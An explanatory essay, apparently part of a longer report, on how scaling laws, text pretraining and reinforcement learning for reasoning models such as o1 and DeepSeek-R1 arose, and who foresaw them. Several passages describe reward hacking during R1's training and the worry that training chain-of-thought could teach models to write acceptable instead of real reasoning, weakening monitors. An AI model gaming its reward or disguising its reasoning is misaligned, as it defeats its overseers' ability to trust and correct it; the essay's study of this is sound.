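The method behind today's language models was published a year before the cake analogy. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015), Dai and Le, who worked at Google, studied recurrent networks that sort documents into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. These networks were hard to train on long documents, so Dai and Le first trained them on unlabelled text and then used the resulting weights as the starting point for the labelled task. They tried two kinds of pretraining. In one, the network predicted the next word. In the other, it read a whole document and then had to reproduce it.

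| Pretraining | Errors, long film reviews | Errors, short film reviews | Errors, newsgroup emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 20.3% | 18.0% |
| Predicting the next word | 7.6% | 21.7% | 15.3% |
| Reproducing the document | 7.2% | 20.3% | 15.6% |

Next-word prediction greatly improved results on long reviews and slightly worsened them on short ones. Dai and Le preferred the other method and suggested that predicting the next word was perhaps "a short-term objective" that taught the network only about the next few words. A reader could not have predicted from the table that this objective would soon produce the most general AI systems anyone had built.

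Another of their results looks more important now. When they pretrained a model on 7.9 million Amazon film reviews by training it to reproduce the text, errors on the short reviews fell to 16.7%. Unlabelled text could substitute for labels and was much cheaper. In 2016, *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* used next-word prediction and reported that it was very effective on every dataset tested.

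Most practitioners still had good reason to rely on labels. In March 2017 the language researcher Richard Socher tweeted that people should spend a week labelling data instead of a month on an unsupervised method. Irpan (2020), in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, quotes the tweet and recalls that, with a few exceptions, the successful applications of the time depended on labels.

In 2018 OpenAI combined next-word pretraining with the transformer, then a year old, in GPT-1. Its developers trained the pretrained model further for each task, as Dai and Le had done. GPT-2 followed in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI trained it on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. GPT-2 could attempt some tasks, such as answering questions, without further training.

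Schulman's interview with Hsu is good evidence of how this looked from inside OpenAI, because it dates from nine months before GPT-3. He said that GPT-2's success had surprised people there and increased an existing "love of scaling things up", and that it was unclear what a better and better language model would be unable to do. Yet when Hsu asked for the most exciting development of the next ten years, Schulman hoped for reinforcement learning systems that could master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Reinforcement learning was his specialty, and he was expressing a hope rather than a forecast. Still, he looked forward most to something other than language models, even after the best evidence available for them had changed his mind.

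### Scaling laws

After GPT-2, it was unclear how much a larger model would gain. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) offered an answer. The researchers trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text, and measured each model's loss. The loss at each position in a text is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average this over many positions. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

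The loss fell along a smooth curve, which made it possible to estimate the performance of a model before anyone had trained it. For models with enough data and training, Kaplan and colleagues fitted

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. A formula of this kind is called a scaling law.

For a model the size of GPT-2, N is about 1.5 × 10⁹. The fraction in brackets is about 58,700, and raising it to the power 0.076 gives a loss of 2.30. For a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the fraction is about 503 and the loss is 1.60. A loss of 2.30 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2.30, or 10%, for the correct next token, and a loss of 1.60 corresponds to 20%. The formula predicts that making a model 117 times larger cuts the loss by 30% and roughly doubles the probability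 of the correct token. These values come from the formula, not from measurements of the two models, which OpenAI trained on different collections of text.

The returns diminish quickly. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%, a point that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also stresses, and halving the loss would take a model roughly 9,000 times larger. Whether a lower loss was worth paying for depended on what it would allow a model to do, which the formula does not predict.

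Extending the curve was also a risk. The largest model used to fit it had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve bending but noted that it must flatten eventually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the law with a floor, L = L∞ + AC^−α, where C is the model size, amount of data or computing power, L∞ is the loss that remains however large C becomes, and A and α are fitted numbers. It treats the law as a local description of experiments, not a general theorem. In early 2020, a person could therefore reasonably have bet either way on whether the curve would hold for models a hundred times larger.

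Another of Kaplan and colleagues' results was nearly as useful for forecasting AI design. They found that changing the ratio of a transformer's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had little effect on the loss if the number of parameters stayed fixed. A forecaster could therefore ignore many details of the architecture and concentrate on how much a developer would spend. This applied only to variations on the transformer, and a different architecture might have followed another curve.

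A 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues, which Irpan discusses, had already found regular scaling in language models. Its exponents implied that a model ten times larger would need about 25 times as much data, while Kaplan and colleagues put the figure between five and six. Irpan attributes the difference to the Kaplan group's assumption of a fixed computing budget, under which it is better to train a very large model briefly.

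### A cool reception for GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters and much the same design as GPT-2. When users put a few examples of a new task in the prompt, the model could often do the task without any change to its weights. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* lists arithmetic, translation into English and unscrambling anagrams among the tasks GPT-3 could do this way.

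Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who followed the field closely, also recorded how little the announcement interested researchers. Two years later, Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that many had mocked the expense of training a model over 100 times larger for moderate gains on benchmarks. One response was titled "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". Opinion changed over the next six months as people saw what the model could write, and the GPT-3 paper won an award.

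The sceptics had read the numbers correctly. A 30% fall in loss is moderate, and Gwern agreed that the standard benchmark scores gave little idea of what the model could do. People had to use the model to find out. So the scaling law predicted the loss well, but nobody could have used it in January 2020 to predict that the model would write working computer code.

### What "unforeseen" could mean

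Some people had already thought of this route. Dai and Le had published the recipe, and LeCun had argued for unsupervised learning in front of the whole field. Irpan mentions an older argument that compressing text well requires finding the patterns in it, so a better compressor should be more intelligent. The "scaling hypothesis" is the view that simple networks become intelligent when developers train them at sufficient scale on varied data. Gwern traces it to a few pioneers of neural networks decades earlier.

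A high probability is much harder to find. None of the 2016 laboratory documents attaches a number to pretraining on text. Irpan had long agreed that unsupervised learning was the right approach, "as soon as we figure out how to do so". Many people probably held some version of that view, which is compatible with almost any probability for a given decade.

Sutskever and Dario Amodei of OpenAI now have a reputation as early believers in scale. Dated documents support part of this reputation. Amodei guided the work of Kaplan and colleagues and co-wrote *AI and Compute* in 2018, whose chart of the computing power used in large training runs Gwern reproduces. Schulman's remark about OpenAI's existing love of scale is further evidence for it. But both men also appear in the credits for Universe, where they worked on the first agents, and Sutskever signed the 2016 goals. Someone can believe strongly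 in scale without expecting text to be the thing to scale, and OpenAI scaled up its Dota system too.

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that people might build very capable AI from existing methods, without any new insight into how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AI and urged safety researchers to prepare for it, since they could begin at once and would otherwise have no solution ready. His argument required only that prosaic AI be likely enough to justify the work, not that it be the most likely outcome. The argument has held up well, although he had in mind a variant of reinforcement learning rather than text prediction. By July 2021, according to a comment quoted in *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, it looked as if prosaic alignment "might be the only kind we get". The post itself argued against the growing focus on transformers and predicted that a completely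 different architecture would soon overtake them, which has not happened among the leading general-purpose models.

Gwern correctly forecast that scaling would continue to work, but his essay came out after GPT-3, so it can't count as a forecast of that model. He wrote that he had expected the curves to start bending before 100 billion parameters. He was also badly wrong in thinking it unlikely that many organisations would change course because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race.

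According to figures in Gwern, training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a whole day. OpenAI estimated that DeepMind had used 1,860, about half as much, three years earlier on AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 system for the board game Go. The computing power for a large language model was therefore nearly within reach in 2017, but the people who controlled it chose to use it for Go.

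OpenAI also paid for small language models while most of the attention went to games. A laboratory can fund a cheap experiment without expecting it to win, so the existence of GPT-1 is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders thought likely. Their decision to spend a hundred times more is better evidence, and they made it only after GPT-2 had worked and Kaplan and colleagues had measured the scaling curve. Amodei, Alec Radford and Tom Brown, three of the scaling paper's ten authors, also appear in the credits for Universe. DeepMind was slower to change. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history concludes that the company fell behind for a while because it underestimated scaling laws around 2019. The review quotes Mallaby's account of Hassabis and his colleagues disparaging OpenAI's work as brute force.

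### Admissions of surprise

Several well-informed people have said they did not expect this route. Irpan, who worked on robot learning, wrote in August 2020 that unsupervised learning had improved far faster than he expected and that GPT-3 was better than he expected. He had assumed that the need for human labels would hold the field back, because a model ten times larger might need far more labels, though it doesn't need ten times as many engineers. Training on text from the web removed much of that obstacle. In 2015 he had guessed that half the progress towards human-level AI would come from computing power and half from better algorithms. He changed this to 65% from computing power and 35% from algorithms, and moved his median date for such AI from 2050 to 2045.

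Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, made a similar admission in 2023. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 had gone further than he thought this approach would, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong. People still argue about whether he had earlier ruled out neural networks in general or only the idea that stacking more layers would be enough.

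Hassabis has given the most specific account. In the excerpt that UX Magazine published, he names two things he misjudged. Language turned out to contain more information about the physical world than he had thought, partly because the people who rate a model's answers have experienced that world. He had also assumed that human behaviour was too varied for the internet to capture, and would have expected a model trained on some fourteen trillion words to be "pathetic". In 2016 nobody, including those who guessed right, had measured how much of that variety the internet captured, which makes his error easier to excuse.

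### How far to trust the memories

Memory can distort any history of who foresaw what. Once a method has succeeded, its early supporters remember their foresight, and others come to believe that they supported it too. Gwern describes researchers hurrying to explain, within months of GPT-3, that they had predicted the result all along. Accounts of early belief in scale therefore deserve little weight unless something written at the time supports them.

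Dated texts are better, but they also need care. The current version of *The Scaling Hypothesis* links to works published years after 2020, so Gwern has edited it since, and a reader who wants to credit a particular sentence should look for an archived copy. In his favour, the essay still contains his surprise at GPT-3 and his wrong guess about an arms race. In his 2022 follow-up, he also marks which of its predictions failed. He says the most important was his belief that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models.

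In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that the field's years of reinforcement learning on games had been "a misstep", and that he had always doubted that games would lead to general intelligence. He remembers wanting agents that could do office work, which fits the 2016 credits for Universe, which list him under web tasks. The credits don't show that he expected language models to come first, and he doesn't claim that he did. He says his own project was far too early because an agent with no prior knowledge almost never stumbled on a reward.

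Admissions of surprise are somewhat more credible than claims of foresight, since they usually reflect badly on the speaker. They can still be self-serving, because a laboratory that fell behind can excuse itself by saying that nobody could have known. The people who admit to surprise are also not a random sample, so we can't use their number to estimate what share of the field was surprised.

The evidence available at the time is a better guide than memory to how predictable this route was. By December 2016, reinforcement learning had recently beaten a world champion at Go, and labelled data had brought image recognition close to human accuracy. Pretraining on text had lowered some error rates in document classification. A probability of perhaps 5% or 10% that text pretraining would become the main route to general-purpose AI seems defensible for a forecaster at that time. A forecaster who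 gave it zero, or left it off the list, had overlooked published results. By February 2020, when GPT-2 and the scaling laws were public, a probability as low as 10% would have been hard to defend. It is therefore accurate to say that most experts in 2016 did not expect this route, but too strong to call it unforeseen. By early 2020, whether people found it unexpected depended mainly on whether they had been following the research.

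Other designs have arrived with much less warning. In 2022 Gwern pointed out that diffusion models, which make an image by gradually removing noise, had come to dominate image generation within about two years. He had not seen anyone argue that people should have expected this.

Forecasters who backed agents in 2016 may also deserve more credit than the arrival of GPT-3 suggests, because they identified an important part of the later training method. By 2025, reinforcement learning had become a major stage in training language models (Karpathy, quoted in Willison, 2025). Developers now also train agents to use computers with a keyboard and mouse, much as OpenAI intended with Universe. However, the forecasters were wrong about what had to come before reinforcement learning, since developers now start from a pretrained language model.

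## Reinforcement learning for reasoning

In mid-2024, OpenAI's main model, GPT-4o, solved about one in ten problems on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high school students (OpenAI, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, 2024). Developers raised such scores by adding a training stage after pretraining, in which a model earns reward for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. The resulting "reasoning models" write a long chain of thought before they answer. The first two to become widely known, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, appeared four months apart.

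### How the training works

The method starts with a pretrained model and a large set of problems with known answers. The model writes several attempts at each problem, each with some reasoning and a final answer. A checker marks the attempts by comparing the final answer with the correct one in mathematics, or by running the code on test cases in programming. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make better attempts more likely and worse ones less likely, then the cycle repeats with new problems.

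"Better" here means better than the model's other attempts at the same problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives its rule in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). If r_i is the reward for attempt i, the advantage of that attempt is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one attempt were right, its advantage would be +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem.

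The advantages then enter the quantity that training maximises. Let ρ be the probability that the updated model gives to an attempt, divided by the probability that the old model gave it. The attempt contributes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. When A is positive, the contribution grows as the attempt becomes more likely, but it stops growing once ρ reaches 1 + ε. This keeps one lucky attempt from changing the model too much in a single step. A small extra penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek updated every 400 steps.

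DeepSeek calls this group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. The second network is usually about as large as the model, so it needs a lot of memory and computing power. The prediction is also hard to make when the reward arrives only at the end. GRPO replaces this prediction with the group's average reward.

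The checker scores only the answer, so a correct attempt earns the same reward whether the reasoning was direct or full of wrong turns. DeepSeek added a reward for placing the reasoning between two markers, but in its first experiment it set no rules about what the reasoning should contain. These rewards do not directly encourage a model to write reasoning that people can follow.

### Forerunners

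Every part of the method was public before o1. By 2020, GPT-3 users had noticed that the model did better at arithmetic when they got it to write out the steps, and Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists screenshots of their conversations. Wei and colleagues made the effect widely known in 2022 with chain-of-thought prompting.

In the same year, researchers found that a model could often produce the right answer on another attempt when its first was wrong. They had it attempt a problem many times and took the most common answer. According to course slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), this raised the Minerva model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 33.6% to 50.3%, although the gains levelled off before 100 attempts.

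STaR, short for "self-taught reasoner", turned such attempts into training data. Zelikman and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning on many problems, kept the reasoning that ended in a correct answer, trained the model on it, and repeated the process. This is close to GRPO. The main difference is that STaR learns only from successes, while GRPO also makes failures less likely.

Other researchers thought a model should earn reward for each sound step as well as for the final answer. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI took this approach in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). That November, Reuters reported that a model from an OpenAI project called Q* could solve grade-school mathematics problems. The name led people to guess that OpenAI had combined a language model with a search algorithm, as DeepMind had combined a neural network with search to play Go.

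These guesses were reasonable, but DeepSeek tried both ideas and could not make either work well. It found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and harder to judge automatically whether a step was correct. The model in training could also exploit a model that judged its steps. Tree search, which explores many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones, worked poorly because a text can continue in vastly more ways than a board game can. DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't prove the ideas unworkable, but the design that worked was simpler than the ones that attracted the most speculation.

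### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, and that o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, break down difficult steps and try another approach when one failed. In OpenAI's charts, scores rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking about each question. The charts plotted computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain required multiplying the computing power.

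OpenAI did not publish o1's training procedure, and outsiders gave different accounts of it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought o1 had learned from human examples of step-by-step reasoning. *o1 a technical primer* concluded that o1 used no explicit search algorithm and had learned to search within its own chain of thought. A detailed forecast of o1's design would therefore have been hard to grade even after the model's release.

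DeepSeek's January 2025 publication showed one method that was sufficient to train a reasoning model, though not whether OpenAI had used the same one. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, with no intermediate training on human examples of reasoning. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, and training ran for 10,400 steps. Its score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times more common.

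The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training and became frequent only after about step 8,000. DeepSeek describes an "aha moment" in which the model learned to reconsider its work. But DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and both scores and answer lengths jumped at that point. Some of what looks like a sudden discovery may therefore have come from the higher limit.

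R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning with an added reward for staying in one language. It finished with a further round of training on about 800,000 examples, followed by more reinforcement learning.

| | GPT-4o | o1 | R1-Zero | R1 |
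|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 9.3% | 74.4% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 50.6% | 77.3% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces, programming contest rating | 808 | 1,673 | 1,444 | 2,029 |

The first two columns are OpenAI's figures from September 2024, and the others are DeepSeek's. Each company ran its own programming tests, so small differences in rating mean little.

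Making a model's reasoning readable can lower its scores, which is useful to know when forecasting later designs. Training on the readable examples cut the AIME score from 77.9% to 59.0%. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of examples, and later stages recovered the loss. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, R1-Zero scored 88.1% and the finished R1 scored 78.8%. In a separate test on a smaller model, the reward for staying in one language left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores. DeepSeek accepted lower scores because users prefer text they can read. A developer whose customers never see the reasoning would have less reason to do so.

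OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought and showed users a summary instead. It wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation. It argued that this requires not training the chain of thought for good behaviour, because such training could teach a model to write acceptable reasoning instead of its real reasoning. OpenAI also cited competitive advantage as a reason for hiding it.

### Who saw it coming

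In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of AI from 2022 onwards. It came out fifteen months before ChatGPT and includes the two main ingredients of reasoning models.

The first appears in his account of 2024, where a language model writes "notes-to-self" that it reads at the next step, so that a stream of text replaces snap judgement. In the story this disappoints, because the models get distracted and drift into gibberish even after further training. In his account of 2025, people now want models that run longer before answering, not bigger ones, and developers use reinforcement learning to train whole systems built around a pretrained model.

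Kokotajlo therefore predicted both reasoning in text and training by reward. He was slightly too pessimistic about timing, since o1 made written reasoning work in the year when it fails in his story. He was wrong about the training tasks, which in his story are games, above all Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and break alliances. He also expected "bureaucracies" of several models that call on one another, whereas o1 and R1 are single models that write one long text. Developers have since built systems of cooperating agents, so he was mainly too early on this point.

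Kokotajlo explained in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), that he had asked what the obvious next step would be for the technology of the time. A model that predicts text can learn to generate it, and then to write a great deal of it on the way to a better answer. He thought he had been lucky with the exact years. He was wrong about games partly because he never estimated their cost. A model needs a great many tokens to process moving images, and a chatbot that plays Minecraft would bring in little extra revenue. Mathematics and programming problems, by contrast, cost little to present and are easy to mark.

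*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded the predictions for 2022 to 2024. By its yearly counts, 19 of 35 were correct, 9 were ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 were wrong. The technical predictions seemed to do better than those about society. One person made most of these judgements in about an hour, largely by intuition, so the totals are rough. Kokotajlo had written the most plausible detailed story he could, and expected events to depart from it quickly. He gave no probabilities, so although his success shows that someone could foresee this design in 2021, it doesn't show how confident that person should have been.

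Earlier forecasts covered at most one of the two ingredients.

| Forecast | Reasoning written as text | Training by reward |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's poll, 2012–13 | Not among the options | Not among the options |
| OpenAI's technical goals, June 2016 | No | For games and robots, with new methods expected for language |
| LeCun's cake, December 2016 | No | Yes, as a small last stage |
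| Schulman's hopes, August 2019 | No | Yes, for mastering unfamiliar games |
| Kokotajlo's scenario, August 2021 | Yes | Yes, mainly through games |

The 2022 poll of language researchers is harder to place in the table because its most popular answer, new ways of formulating problems and designing tasks, arguably covers training on checkable answers but would also cover many other things.

The idea was common inside the laboratories. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes combining language models with reinforcement learning in the style of DeepMind's Go programs as a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. Lightman, a member of the o1 team, had led the 2023 work on step-by-step supervision, so an outsider who followed OpenAI's publications could have seen that the company cared about this problem.

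There was also plenty of evidence for rival designs. Gwern's directory lists papers from 2023 in which models explore trees or graphs of possible thoughts, debate one another, pass problems to conventional planning software, or pause for a few meaningless tokens before answering. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* also appeared that year. It seems defensible for a forecaster at the end of 2023 to have given a probability of perhaps a third to a half that a leading company would, within two years, release a model trained by reward to write long chains of thought. Near-certainty would have required information from inside a laboratory. A forecaster who gave 5% had probably not looked at the work on STaR or step-by-step supervision.

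### Why it worked this time

Reinforcement learning had a poor record on open-ended tasks, as with OpenAI's web agents in 2016. Language model developers used it from about 2022, but mainly to make answers more agreeable to human raters.

The leading explanation for the change is that the method needs a strong pretrained model. Under the advantage formula, a group of attempts teaches the model something only if at least one succeeds and at least one fails. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^16, so pretraining helps by raising p. For p = 15.6%, R1-Zero's average on AIME before reinforcement learning, the chance is 93%. For p = 0.1%, it is 1.6%, and nearly all the computing power is wasted.

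DeepSeek's early failures support this account. Its researchers first tried the method on two small models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method succeeded with models of 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters.

Reinforcement learning seems to work better when the starting model already handles the kind of problem well, which depends on its pretraining data as well as its size. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and it reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version its developer had tuned conventionally.

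Cursor, which makes software for programmers, found a similar relationship. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company continued pretraining an existing open model, with an emphasis on code, and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, adds that a lower loss after the continued pretraining led to better results after reinforcement learning.

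LeCun's argument about bits supports the same conclusion. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training. If the checker only marked each one right or wrong, its verdicts contain at most 5.3 million bits in total, or two thirds of a megabyte. The base model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The checker's feedback was too little to teach a model mathematics from nothing, but it could teach a model which of its existing habits lead to correct answers.

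Reinforcement learning for reasoning also required a reliable checker. DeepSeek used a second model to score helpfulness in the final stage of R1's training, and found that this model's scores could keep rising while performance on programming problems fell. This is reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit flaws in the reward instead of doing the task. DeepSeek therefore used these scores only in the last 400 steps. Rules that check a final answer are much harder to exploit, so training can continue for thousands of steps. This also explains why the gains came first in mathematics and programming. Human judges did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some writing tasks, where no such checker exists.

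Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning adds less than it appears to. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved as many problems or more when both were given many attempts. In *Reasoning With Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) obtained much of the same improvement without further training by changing how they sampled answers from the original model.

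A made-up example shows how both of Yue and colleagues' results can be true. Suppose a pretrained model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. On average, it solves 5% of them with one attempt at each and over 99% with 100 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning then raises the chance to 90% on eight of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other two. The trained model solves 72% on average with one attempt at each, but it can't solve more than 80% with any number of attempts.

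The reliability is still very valuable, because a user normally wants one answer and can't pick the right one out of a hundred. Choosing the most common answer doesn't solve that problem when the right answer is rare. For GPT-4o, doing this with 64 answers raised the AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that o1 used the same base model as GPT-4o. If so, the rise from GPT-4o's 9.3% to o1's 74.4% came from post-training and the longer reasoning it made possible.

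It is also unclear how much text from other AI models affected DeepSeek's experiment. The company did not deliberately include such text in pretraining, but it acknowledges that some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. Its base model may therefore have seen worked reasoning that a model of 2020 could not have seen. The result with Qwen2-Math-7B partly eases this concern, because that model was released in August 2024, before o1, and still improved with reinforcement learning.

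The failures of 2016 were evidence about reinforcement learning without pretraining, and a forecaster would be mistaken to treat them as evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Once GPT-3 existed, those results were much weaker evidence about the method's prospects, but few people seem to have revised their estimates.

### Computing power after pretraining

Until 2024, almost all the growth in training was in pretraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* states that OpenAI increased pretraining about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. OpenAI increased it another tenfold for GPT-4.5, which it then quietly retired.

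Reinforcement learning for reasoning began as a small addition to pretraining, as *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* also notes. DeepSeek's figures suggest that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 took roughly 1% to 3% as many calculations as pretraining their base model. That model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. The two reinforcement learning runs took 142,000 chip hours. Each chip can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, and Epoch AI, a research group, assumes that reinforcement learning achieves 5% to 20% of that maximum, which gives a total of 2.5 × 10²² to 1.0 × 10²³ calculations for the two runs. The share of chip hours was higher, perhaps 2% to 5%, because pretraining uses the chips more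 efficiently.

DeepSeek put the cost of making R1 from its base model at $294,000, including the R1-Zero run. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the newsletter Transformer, argues that across the industry, training for reasoning offered gains comparable to those from larger models at a tiny fraction of the price. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI used the same base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that later training alone produced 18 months of improvement.

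The share then rose quickly. In early 2026 Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reported that the company used 20 times as much reinforcement learning as it had for its previous model, on the same pretrained base. Training after pretraining took more computing power than pretraining. If most of this later training was reinforcement learning, the previous model's share was at least about 5%.

| Model | Training after pretraining, compared with pretraining |
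|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | About 1% to 3% (estimate) |
| Cursor's Composer 1.5, early 2026 | Over 100% |

These two models do not establish a trend for the whole industry. Cursor specialises in programming, where answers are easy to check, and a company that builds on an existing base model has good reason to spend its money on the later stages of training. A laboratory that pretrains a very large general model could spend a much smaller share on those stages.

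How far the share can rise depends on the returns to reinforcement learning, which people disagree about. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning mostly teaches models to make good use of longer answers, so developers must pay for the benefit again each time someone asks a question. He also estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model think 100 times longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast, and that there is too little data on how reinforcement learning scales to support firm conclusions. The point about data also applies to optimistic forecasts.

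Companies may also move back towards pretraining once the easy gains from reinforcement learning run out. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, expected this. In remarks quoted by Transformer, he wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" and would resume once returns on reasoning fell to the same level. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has since fixed problems with its pretraining and can scale up both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Some prominent researchers now expect a third approach that relies on neither.

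The share of training devoted to reinforcement learning matters to safety researchers. "A pretrained transformer with reinforcement learning" describes both R1 and Composer 1.5, but reinforcement learning was a small part of R1's training and the larger part of Composer 1.5's. Korbak and colleagues' worry that heavy reinforcement learning could make written reasoning less legible therefore applies more strongly to Composer 1.5. R1-Zero already mixed languages when reinforcement learning took only a few percent of the computing power. A list of possible designs should therefore separate models by how much reinforcement learning they receive, and researchers who test a monitor on a model with little reinforcement learning should repeat the test on one with much more.

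## Tools or agents: forecasts from economic pressure

Some forecasters asked what buyers and developers would want, without naming an architecture or training method. They disagreed most about whether advanced AI would be a tool or an agent. A tool answers a question and leaves a person to act on the answer, while an agent pursues a task through its own actions, such as running programs or sending messages.

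### Karnofsky's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, then a director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tools in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, was a non-profit that hoped to find safe goals for a superintelligent machine. Karnofsky replied that the machine might not need goals of its own. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore.

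Karnofsky described both tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool then explains that action and its likely results to the user, while an agent carries it out. Programmers who can separate the steps can leave out the execution. He thought that nearly all existing software allowed this, and that a tool should be "our default picture" of AGI.

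People had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that anyone so reckless wouldn't apply a theory of safe goals either, so the remedy was security measures against such launches. That answers what safety researchers should work on, but it gives no reason to think agents are less likely. He also expected people to give a tool more freedom gradually, for example by no longer reviewing its data requests once reviews stopped finding problems.

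Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) is mostly about safety, and argues that displaying a plan protects nobody if people can't check it. It also makes a short economic argument. Yudkowsky pointed out that most software acts without asking. A car changes its fuel mix without consulting the driver, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that do consult them, so they overestimate how common such programs are. Asking makes sense only when a person's advice is worth the trouble of getting it, and Yudkowsky thought it usually isn't.

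### Gwern's case for agents

Gwern developed the economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. He started from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps make up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed.

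The cost of keeping a person involved therefore grows as the AI improves. Suppose a machine works for nine hours and a person checks the result for one hour.

| Machine time | Checking time | Total | Speed-up from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours | 1.1 times |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours | 2 times |
| 0.1 hours | 1 hour | 1.1 hours | 11 times |

Human checking may also stop improving quality. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a program, the human partner at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. He also argued that buyers want results and accept advice only as a substitute, just as they would rather be driven somewhere than get excellent directions. He acknowledged that laws and fear of rare disasters could slow the shift to agents,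 but he expected the economic pressure to remain.

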